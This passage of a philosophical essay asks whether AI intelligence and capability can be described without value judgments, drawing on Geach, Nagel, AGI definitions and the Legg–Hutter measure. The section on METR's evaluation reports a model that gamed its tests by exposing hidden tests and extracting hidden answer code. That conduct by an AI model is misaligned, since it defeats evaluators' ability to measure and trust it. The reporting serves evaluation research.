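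This way of thinking was not dominant for most of the next two thousand years, when Christians valued piety above mental aptitude and kings claimed to rule by divine or inherited right. Cave dates its revival in Europe to the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talent to replace birth as a qualification for power and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. In the nineteenth century, scientists measured skulls to try to prove the supposed ranking of races, but the facts didn't support it. Francis Galton then argued that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. He invented the word "eugenics" for the project of improving the human stock through breeding.

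Binet did not design his test for fine rankings, but American psychologists, several of them active eugenicists, adopted it and came to use it that way. Lewis Terman published a revised and expanded version in 1916 and predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in a 1923 book that ranked Europeans of "Nordic" descent at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had contributed to racial segregation and to much stricter immigration laws.

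Cave says this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want people to stop using the word. These qualifications are necessary, because a test may measure something even if eugenicists liked it, just as skull measurement didn't fail because of the motives of the people who tried it. The history also contains some evidence against the stronger versions of the critics' view. Values may have led researchers to their questions, but didn't fully control the answers. The men who measured skulls wanted a particular answer and didn't get it, and Brigham abandoned his conclusion although it suited his politics.

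The history better supports the claim that people hear a ranking of worth in the word "intelligence". Cave suggests that this still affects how people think about AI. He quotes a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists claimed that everything civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Ian Deary, a psychologist who studies intelligence, writes more modestly that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership, altruism or many other things that people value. Cave also cites research showing that academic fields that prize "brilliance", including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans.

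He offers most of the links to AI as hypotheses. One is that affluent white men worry most about superintelligent machines because claims to superior intelligence have long been used to justify their position. Even if this explains who worries, it doesn't show whether they are right.

### Three choices in defining AGI

Many companies and researchers say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices made in defining the terms. The definitions differ, for example, in how general a system has to be, whether groups working together count as well as individual systems, and whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing.

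OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the most obvious value choice by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, the ability to comfort a dying relative counts toward AGI only so far as people pay for it. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed an even more commercial test for what they call artificial capable intelligence, in which a system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. OpenAI could reply that it never said unpaid work was worth less, and that a machine able to do most paid jobs would change society enough to deserve a name. That defence is reasonable, but it appeals to what matters to society, which supports the claim that values helped to set the definition.

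*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, excludes physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say this choice is unexplained, and they find it odd because physical tasks seem no harder to test than others. They contrast it with a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed in 2010, in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system that writes excellent legal briefs but has no body could do very well under the DeepMind framework but would fail Wozniak's test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that favouring mental tasks over physical ones means treating mental tasks as more valuable, and that it may also influence what companies build.

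*Levels of AGI* also considers only a system's results, not how it gets them. The DeepMind researchers argue that results are easier to test, while nobody yet understands much of what goes on inside many AI systems. This approach excludes definitions that require consciousness, or that require a machine to learn as a child does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that what counts as "easier" or "more useful" always depends on someone's purposes, and that definitions influence which research gets funded. They cite a researcher who knew of no grant offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI.

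This last case is the weakest of the three. A definition can affect funding without having been chosen for ethical reasons, and researchers of any politics have good reason to leave out processes they don't know how to test for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention a non-ethical reason for leaving processes out. Experiments should settle whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results, so a definition shouldn't assume the result in advance.

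Their argument is stronger when they discuss the purpose of a shared definition. The DeepMind researchers wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. One definition may not be best for all three. Someone worried about dangerous systems might weigh a single harmful ability heavily, while someone tracking progress toward generality would care much more about breadth.

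### The case against AGI as the main goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, turned this criticism into a recommendation to the field. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same term and so believe that they share a goal when they don't.
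- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts make claims hard to refute. For example, researchers can claim to have found "imagination" in a model that links objects in a picture to their wider context, without checking whether this resembles the human faculty.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one. The paper puts the Legg–Hutter measure in this category.
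- Goal lottery: luck, money or prestige leads researchers to adopt goals that lack scientific or social merit, such as getting the top score on a popular benchmark.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it should be good at.
- Normalized exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out affected communities, other disciplines and institutions that can't afford the computing power.

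In discussing exclusion, they cite December 2024 reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition is much narrower than the charter's and illustrates how a company can use one term for different goals with different audiences.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They also consider the opposing view, that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They grant that *Levels of AGI* arguably avoids some of the confusion about goals and risks, and that they can't rule out a better definition. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals.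 They also think the term has acquired so much cultural significance that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting hopes and fears onto it.

The objection about unity is persuasive against anyone who wants AGI to be the only goal, but less so against a laboratory that treats it as one goal among several. The paper gives many examples of bad science and exclusion but doesn't measure how much talk of AGI adds to them. Most of the problems it describes would exist without the term. Researchers can chase benchmark scores, for instance, without believing in AGI.

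If the field must have a single overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal could easily produce another illusion of consensus, even though it sounds unobjectionable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope that democratic procedures could settle such disagreements legitimately. Researchers would then know how to choose a goal, but they would still need a way to tell whether they had reached it.

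### The complaint that this view offers nothing to measure with

A critic who rejects every definition of AGI can't say whether a given system meets one. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how serious this is by asking how well independent judges could use rival definitions to decide whether a system is AGI. He scored each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, and separately recorded who wrote it, who profits from a verdict and who may change the rule.

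| Definition of AGI | Can judges test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is the comparison precise? | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches a well-educated adult across a full range of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
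| Learns unfamiliar skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No shared definition, because intelligence depends on values | Low | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The critics' position fares worst. It gets a low score for testability, and Aguilera Briones could not score it on anything else because it contains no threshold. But he accepts the critics' premise that definitions of AGI include value judgments, and he says a low score means that a definition is unsuitable for adjudication, not that it is mistaken. He also assigned the scores himself, and acknowledges that independent judges would have to repeat the exercise to validate it.

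His main example, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, shows why the critics still have a point. The claim could be true if performance on a chosen set of tasks is enough. But if a system must match the adult across the full range of mental abilities, the claim was false of the systems researchers tested in 2025, which did well on knowledge but very badly at storing long-term memories. It also failed under François Chollet's definition based on efficient learning, which he developed together with a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, which people find easy.

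Newer systems might get different verdicts, but better scores can't tell anyone which of the definitions to use, and that is the critics' point.

The complaint is therefore a fair one against people who refuse to define AGI but still want to help decide whether it has arrived. It doesn't show that they have nothing to measure. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend that benchmark makers document their choices, and HELM is a working example. The 2025 paper recommends that researchers define specific, measurable properties before arguing that they are desirable. It is much easier to test whether a system "detects toxic comments in English" than whether it "is generally intelligent".

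### From values to beneficiaries

Even if the critics are right that values influence every definition of intelligence, they need a further premise to conclude that nobody can assess a system's intelligence without saying who benefits.

A test like Binet's exists because people cared about schooling, and its makers chose the questions with that in mind. But a teacher who wants to help a child and an official who wants to remove her from the school can agree that she answered 26 out of 40 questions correctly without first settling whose interests the test serves. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept something close to this. They say that once researchers have made the background choices about tasks and standards, they should evaluate the research only by considerations that help to get at the truth.

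A value also differs from a beneficiary. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical values" broadly, for any consideration about which actions or outcomes are worth pursuing. A mathematician might want to know whether a machine can prove a theorem only because she finds the question interesting. Her interest explains why she runs the test, but she doesn't have to name anyone who would benefit if the machine succeeded.

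One way to close the gap is to assume that calling a system intelligent recommends it, since it makes sense to ask to whom something is recommended. But people can use the word without recommending anything, as the burglar example shows, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished judging how far something has a quality from judging that the quality is good. The assumption is more plausible for advertisements, where "our most intelligent model" is meant to attract customers.

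The argument from inductive risk supplies a better premise. If a hospital tests a program on 200 X-rays with fractures and it finds 190 of them, somebody has to decide how many missed fractures are acceptable before saying whether the program can read X-rays. That decision depends on what a missed fracture does to a patient, how often the program reports fractures that aren't there, and who would otherwise read the scans. Nobody can sensibly set the pass mark without considering the people affected, so here they do enter the assessment.

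But the hospital could publish both error rates and let others set their own pass marks. So the premise has to be that an assessment is incomplete until someone reaches a verdict on the results. That is plausible when a regulator is deciding whether to license the program, or when a contract gives a company new rights once it has achieved AGI. It is much harder to defend when a researcher only wants to report that the program found 190 of 200 fractures.

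## The reply that an ability can be described without being approved of

A researcher who reports that a program found 190 of 200 fractures has described what the program can do without recommending it to anyone. Defenders of neutral description think any ability can be described this way, including the abilities that count toward intelligence. They accept that "intelligent" usually sounds like praise, but hold that a careful speaker can drop the praise and keep the description. They can draw on philosophers who used burglars, tennis players and anaemic animals as examples.

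### "Good" needs a noun

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that "good" works like "big" and not like "red". "A red book" splits into two facts, that the thing is a book and that it is red. "A big flea" doesn't split this way, because a flea is an animal and a big flea would then be a big animal. Geach applied the same test to "good". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. But you couldn't find out that it is a good car by one of you learning that it is good and the other that it is a car. Geach concluded that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind.

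This part of Geach's argument supports Carrico, who said much the same about enhancement. But Geach also argued that "good" is descriptive when it is attached to a noun. Someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could say exactly what makes a good batting wicket. Calling a man a good burglar does not commend him, but a commando leader who needed burglars for a mission would find the description useful.

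Geach's opponents at Oxford thought that "good" must mainly commend, because what makes a knife good has nothing to do with what makes a stomach good, and commendation seemed to be all that the two uses shared. Geach answered with an analogy from arithmetic. There is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and the square of five doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. In the same way, once we know what a knife is, what counts as a good one doesn't depend on who likes knives.

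Geach's claim that nothing is just plain bad is harder to accept. A person can think that a nerve gas works perfectly as a nerve gas and is still an evil thing. Geach would have asked, "An evil what?" He said that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but that it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good or bad event. Many people will think it does. Defenders of neutral description can leave this argument unsettled, though, because they only need the use of "good" that goes with a noun, and calling something a good, or effective, nerve gas gives nobody a reason to be glad that it exists.

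The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed Geach's point. In *On Goodness and Normativity*, she rejected the inference that because there are good people, good tennis players and good toasters, they must all share one property, goodness. She held that things are good in particular ways, and she distinguished being good at something from being good for someone. In Anthropic's market experiment, Claude Opus was good at selling a broken bicycle. The sale was good for the seller but bad for the colleague who paid $65.

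"Good at" requires an activity, while "good for" requires a beneficiary. If "intelligent" belongs with "good at", asking for whom a system is intelligent is like asking for whom somebody is good at chess. (The answer "for a ten-year-old" would give a comparison group, not a beneficiary.) "Enhancement" is closer to "good for", at least on the welfarist definition, which may be why Carrico's question seems natural there and a little forced when critics apply it to intelligence.

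### Finding anaemia without deploring it

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel replied to people who thought that social scientists could never keep their values out of their findings. He distinguished two kinds of value judgment, using anaemia as his example. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, so it is less able to keep its internal temperature steady. An investigator who concludes from the evidence that an animal is anaemic makes what Nagel called a characterizing value judgment, an estimate of the degree to which a recognized condition is present. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable, she makes an appraising value judgment.

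An investigator can establish that an animal is anaemic without having a view on whether this is bad. But nobody can consistently deplore the animal's anaemia without being able to establish, separately, that the animal has it. Similarly, someone who is alarmed that an AI model can design a poison needs some way of showing that it can.

Nagel quoted an opponent who said that a strictly factual account of a concentration camp, with no mention of cruelty, would be a bitter satire. Nagel agreed that many descriptions that look factual express value judgments, and that separating the facts from the judgments is often difficult and usually inconvenient. He pointed out that physicists are in the same position when they call a chronometer inaccurate or a pump inefficient. But he denied that anyone had shown the separation to be impossible in principle.

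The chronometer is perhaps a better model for AI than the sick animal. Replacing "inaccurate" with "loses four seconds a day" removes the disapproval and gives more precise information. A navigator might then reject the chronometer while a cook keeps it, because they need different levels of accuracy. It is much less obvious that anyone could replace "cruel" in this way without losing part of its meaning.

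The word "normal" creates a separate problem for the anaemia example. Nagel admitted that the normal number of red cells is vague and varies with age and altitude. That vagueness does little harm, but someone also has to decide which sense of "normal" to use. An average for the species involves no value, but if "normal" means enough cells for the animal to live well, the definition includes a view about what is good for animals, and every investigator who applies it inherits that view without making any appraisal herself. Nagel's distinction shows that people can apply a standard without endorsing it, but it is less help in judging how they came to have that standard.

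### Whether the praise comes off the word

Pekka Väyrynen argued in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the evaluation people hear in thick words such as "lewd" generally isn't part of what the words mean. Some of his evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display will avoid calling a show lewd, but she will usually be just as reluctant to say that it wasn't lewd, or to ask whether it was. If condemnation were part of what "the show was lewd" asserts, denying the sentence should remove it. But the denial still suggests condemnation, much as the question "have you stopped cheating?" suggests that you have cheated.

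Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that an evaluation can follow from plain facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her argument, an act that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it, so anyone who accepts the description has to accept the condemnation. Her critics applied the same reasoning to "lewd", a word they disliked. If a show is an overt sexual display, it is lewd, and if it is lewd, it is bad in some way. Plenty of people accept that the show is an overt sexual display but deny that it is bad in any way, and they don't contradict themselves. At least one of the two steps must therefore fail, though philosophers disagree about which.

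The same steps are available for intelligence:

1. The system solved 45 of 50 unfamiliar problems.
2. So it is intelligent.
3. So it is good in some way.

If the second step fails, as Väyrynen's view would suggest, researchers can go on calling systems intelligent without praising them. If the first step fails, because no set of results is enough to make a thing intelligent, they can't conclude from a test that a system is intelligent. Either way, they can still report the 45 problems, because only the use of the word "intelligent" is in doubt.

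The critics can appeal to McDowell's argument that no neutral description captures exactly when such a word applies. On this view, the only reason to put these 50 problems in the test, rather than some other set, is that somebody admired whatever it takes to solve them. Väyrynen has replied that the difficulty of finding a neutral description may have nothing to do with evaluation, since ordinary descriptive words whose use shifts with context are also hard to put in other terms.

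The critics' point matters to anyone who wants a test to match the everyday meaning of "intelligence", but it doesn't make reporting a score of 45 out of 50 any less neutral.

### Capability as a disposition

Some AI researchers avoid the word "intelligence". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses "capability" instead, because nobody agrees on a definition of intelligence and the word may bring in assumptions from biology. Even "shutdown avoidance" is used in the paper only as a label for outputs grouped by a scoring rule, with no claim that the system wants to stay on. Applying the label in this way is what Nagel called a characterizing judgment.

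The paper also describes capability as clearly observable, which is too quick. What researchers observe is performance. A capability is a disposition, like the solubility of a sugar lump that spends its whole existence in a dry cupboard. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), gave the most careful account of what such a disposition would be. Slightly simplified, it runs:

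*A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which this reliably holds: if the model's output is best explained as directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X.*

Harding and Sharadin explain the parts with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Before testing him, somebody has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. He has to succeed reliably, since he could get one vase right by luck. Background conditions matter because a badly lit room can spoil his results without removing his ability. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each next word.

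The unusual clause is the one about what the output is directed at. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he had memorized the labels, or because the forgeries happened to be the most worn, but neither would show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model told to answer "57" to whatever comes next will get the sum of 23 and 34 right without adding anything. The same thing happens outside toy cases. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

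Harding and Sharadin say for convenience that a model "tries" to do X, without implying anything about will or consciousness. They judge whether it is trying by its behaviour. If a model is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 but stay the same when "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. An examiner runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and counts the successes among the rest. If few attempts remain, the examiner should be wary of claiming anything.

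On this account, a content filter that blocked every harmful answer would mask the model's ability without removing it. Training a model on human ratings of its answers mostly changes how often it tries to do harmful things, not whether it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit that extreme cases are a problem for the definition. If such training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say that it had lost the ability, but the definition may imply that it still had it. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some way of succeeding be practically available to the model.

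The definition doesn't include a beneficiary or anyone's approval, and X can be adding numbers or writing fraudulent emails. But someone has to say what counts as success at X before the definition can be applied.

### Abilities that nobody should want used

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be superb at planning and care only about the number of paperclips in the world. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an intelligent system whose final goal was to be unintelligent would soon lose its intelligence.

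This is a bolder claim than Nagel's, because two judgments can be distinct even though the things they are about always occur together. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things, but a vet who finds one can count on the other. Somebody could therefore agree with Nagel and still hope that sufficiently intelligent machines would turn out to have decent goals. Bostrom denied that such machines must have decent goals. His thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build a brilliant paperclip maximizer. It is also plausible partly because his definition of intelligence leaves out the choice of ends, and people who think that choosing ends well is part of intelligence will object to that.

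People who work on AI safety have a more practical reason to want neutral descriptions. Harding and Sharadin list abilities that testers ask about, including designing new toxic molecules, helping people develop pathogens and writing effective phishing emails. Anyone who wants to stop a model from doing these things has to be able to find out whether it can. The sentence "this model is too capable to release" plainly makes sense, but it would be muddled if calling a system capable always expressed approval. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), which tests how far AI models can work on their own, concentrated on what the model could do instead of on its goals or habits. It considered capability the more important limit on the risk that people catastrophically lose control of current models.

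This refutes the idea that measuring an ability means endorsing it. It is less effective against critics who say only that values are involved, since testers ask about pathogens because they don't want people to die, and that disapproval is also a value. Harding and Sharadin also admit that how reliable a model has to be before we say it "can" do something depends on the ability. One correct sum doesn't show that a model can add, but a single situation in which it produces hate speech may be enough to worry about. This helps the critics, because values then partly determine what the answer "yes" requires, as in the argument from inductive risk.

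### A model that cheated on its test

METR's evaluation of Sol is a good test of the reply, because everybody involved wanted a plain description of an ability and METR still couldn't settle on a number. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. This isn't how long a model can work alone, and when AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

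To find the horizon, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve of this kind:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. This is the standard model of capability from psychological testing, with human working time in place of difficulty. It gives an average success rate for each task length, but tasks of similar length can have very different results. When METR first measured GPT-5, its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks taking 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

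Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs, Sol hid code that revealed the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

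| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR said it didn't consider any of these a robust measurement, because the result depended too heavily on which runs it classed as cheating and how it treated them. Excluding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out two of the three estimates. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so Sol's rate of cheating may not be fixed.

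The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once it can stand behind it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's table of horizons, read on 6 October 2026, had no logged update after 8 May, before the Sol evaluation.

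The three numbers partly reflect three opinions about cheating, but the scale itself gives a reason to reject the largest, even for someone who doesn't disapprove of cheating. Its units are hours of honest work. Suppose an expert needs 30 hours to solve a task, but anyone who looks for the hidden answer can find it in ten minutes. A model that copies the answer would get credit for 30 hours' worth of ability, though it has only shown that it can do something that might take a person ten minutes.

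Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated is the rule closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, since an output that copies a hidden answer isn't directed at solving the problem. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, confuses what the model can do with what it tends to do. It understates Sol's capability if Sol could have solved a 20-hour task but stole the answer instead. But if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, leaving those runs out removes its failures and overstates its capability. A run in which Sol cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task. The better definition of capability therefore leads to the estimate with an upper limit of 11,400 hours.

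METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which made the model. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. So the judgment is reasonable, but it isn't fully independent of OpenAI.

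### Does the success standard say what the ability is for?

Geach's opponents claimed that you could understand "good hygrometer" without knowing what hygrometers are for. Geach replied that you don't really know what "hygrometer" means unless you know that it measures humidity, so the description already includes an end. By the same reasoning, nobody can say that a model "can do" a software task without knowing what the task is supposed to achieve. METR therefore had to say something about ends when it decided whether copying the answer counted as achieving that.

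That end is very modest, though. You can recognize a good hygrometer without knowing whether its owner is protecting paintings or storing explosives. Nagel made a similar point about a man who needs a car and can borrow the money either from a bank or, without interest, from his friends. His hatred of owing his friends a favour determines which he chooses, but it doesn't affect the truth of the statement that either loan would get him the car. "Sol's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure" is the same kind of statement, and a person who admires a clever cheat can accept it.

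Larger purposes do influence the choice of standard. A company that wants working software should count a copied answer as a failure, because the company still has no program that works on anything new. A security team that wants to know whether a model can break out of a test environment should count the same run as a success, though it would need a scale based on how long people take to find such exploits. Harding and Sharadin say that anyone who wants to know how a model will do in a particular job has to decide how much inaccuracy a successful answer may contain. A 1% error is harmless in a crowd estimate but unacceptable in a payroll.

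How often a model must succeed raises the same issue. Metavert, drawing on METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and GPT-5.2 one of about 5.9 hours. At 80% reliability, the figures are about 70 and 66 minutes. Both gaps are very uncertain, but on these estimates Opus looks twice as capable to someone who can check the work and discard failures and barely ahead to someone who can't, and both descriptions are accurate.

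So the reply does remove "for whom?" from claims about what a system can do. "This model solves this task under these conditions" is complete without naming a beneficiary. Harding and Sharadin set aside claims about what a person can do with a model, such as whether an inexperienced programmer could use it to create malware. Those claims describe the person as well as the model.

Describing an ability still requires partial answers to "For what ends?" and "At what cost?" A tester has to say what counts as success, and how often, but needn't say why anyone would want the task done. METR stops each run at a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process, and checks whether the text limit was too tight. A claim about ability that leaves out these limits is incomplete in much the way Carrico complained of. The description doesn't cover losses to other people, such as the colleague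 with the expensive bicycle, and anyone who wants to call the ability an improvement still has to answer all three questions.

The reply works for only one ability at a time. Geach could explain what a good burglar is and what a good hygrometer is, but he thought it senseless to ask which is better. A single ranking of systems by intelligence requires somebody to compare success at many unrelated things.

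## The reply that intelligence is the ability to reach any goal

One way to rank systems without choosing among tasks is to count every task, as the Legg–Hutter measure does. If it works, nobody has to say what the intelligence is for, because the score covers every goal that a program could specify.

### From psychologists' definitions to a guessing game

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, that they thought took a similar view. Binet wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances, W. V. Bingham of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever you want in life. All ten describe somebody dealing with their surroundings, and most imply that the person has a goal and can't know in advance what situations will come up. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence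 measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. To test an agent, the tester has to convey a goal to it. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would rule out dogs and most machines. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only fixed aim is to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore different environments, although the board and the rules are the same.

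Their example is a game called Two Coins. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head makes an average of 50 cents a round, and always guessing two makes 25 cents. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an intelligent player would eventually notice this and switch to guessing two.

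### The formula

An agent's intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
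- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
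- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.
- Υ(π) is the resulting score, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Anyone who marks 58 wrong is relying on Occam's razor, and agents that rely on it also score higher under the weights in Υ.

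The limit on total reward also settles how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition with an adjustable setting for patience. Because they capped the total, each environment has to fix how its rewards are spread over time. If the rewards in Two Coins were at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, a player who spent ten rounds studying the coins would have little left to win.

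Simple agents score roughly as one would expect. An agent that acts at random does badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It weighs every environment consistent with what it has seen so far and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left a practical test for later.

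### Why no goal seems to need naming

A critic who asks "intelligent for what ends?" seems to get the answer "any". Legg and Hutter's sum includes environments that reward curing diseases and environments that reward spreading them. An agent can't score highly by suiting one person's purposes, and, as with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a high score doesn't show whether anyone should be glad of the agent. Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the measure's merits and write that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

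The sum gives more weight to goals that are simpler to describe, though. Suppose two environments contain the same house, but one rewards the agent whenever the hall light is on and the other whenever the elderly resident is comfortable, which takes 200 more bits to describe. The light then counts about 10^60 times as much as the resident's comfort. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

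Occam's razor justifies this only in part. It is a principle about which explanations to believe, and an agent that doesn't yet know what earns reward has good reason to try simple guesses first. But the person assessing the agent may already know that the goal is the resident's comfort, and she has no reason to care less about comfort because it takes more bits to describe.

On the same page as their claim of objectivity, Legg and Hutter also admitted that the length of a program depends on the reference machine, and that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

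### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

A task that takes one line in one programming language can take a page in another. But a general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. For many purposes, the choice of machine is therefore unimportant. If a file takes a billion bits to describe, a translator of 1,000 bits hardly matters. But Υ uses the lengths as exponents, so a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

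Two imaginary agents and two environments are enough to show the effect. Agent A scores 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. On one machine, the shortest descriptions of environments 1 and 2 are 1 bit and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped. The table adds agent C, which does well in both environments.

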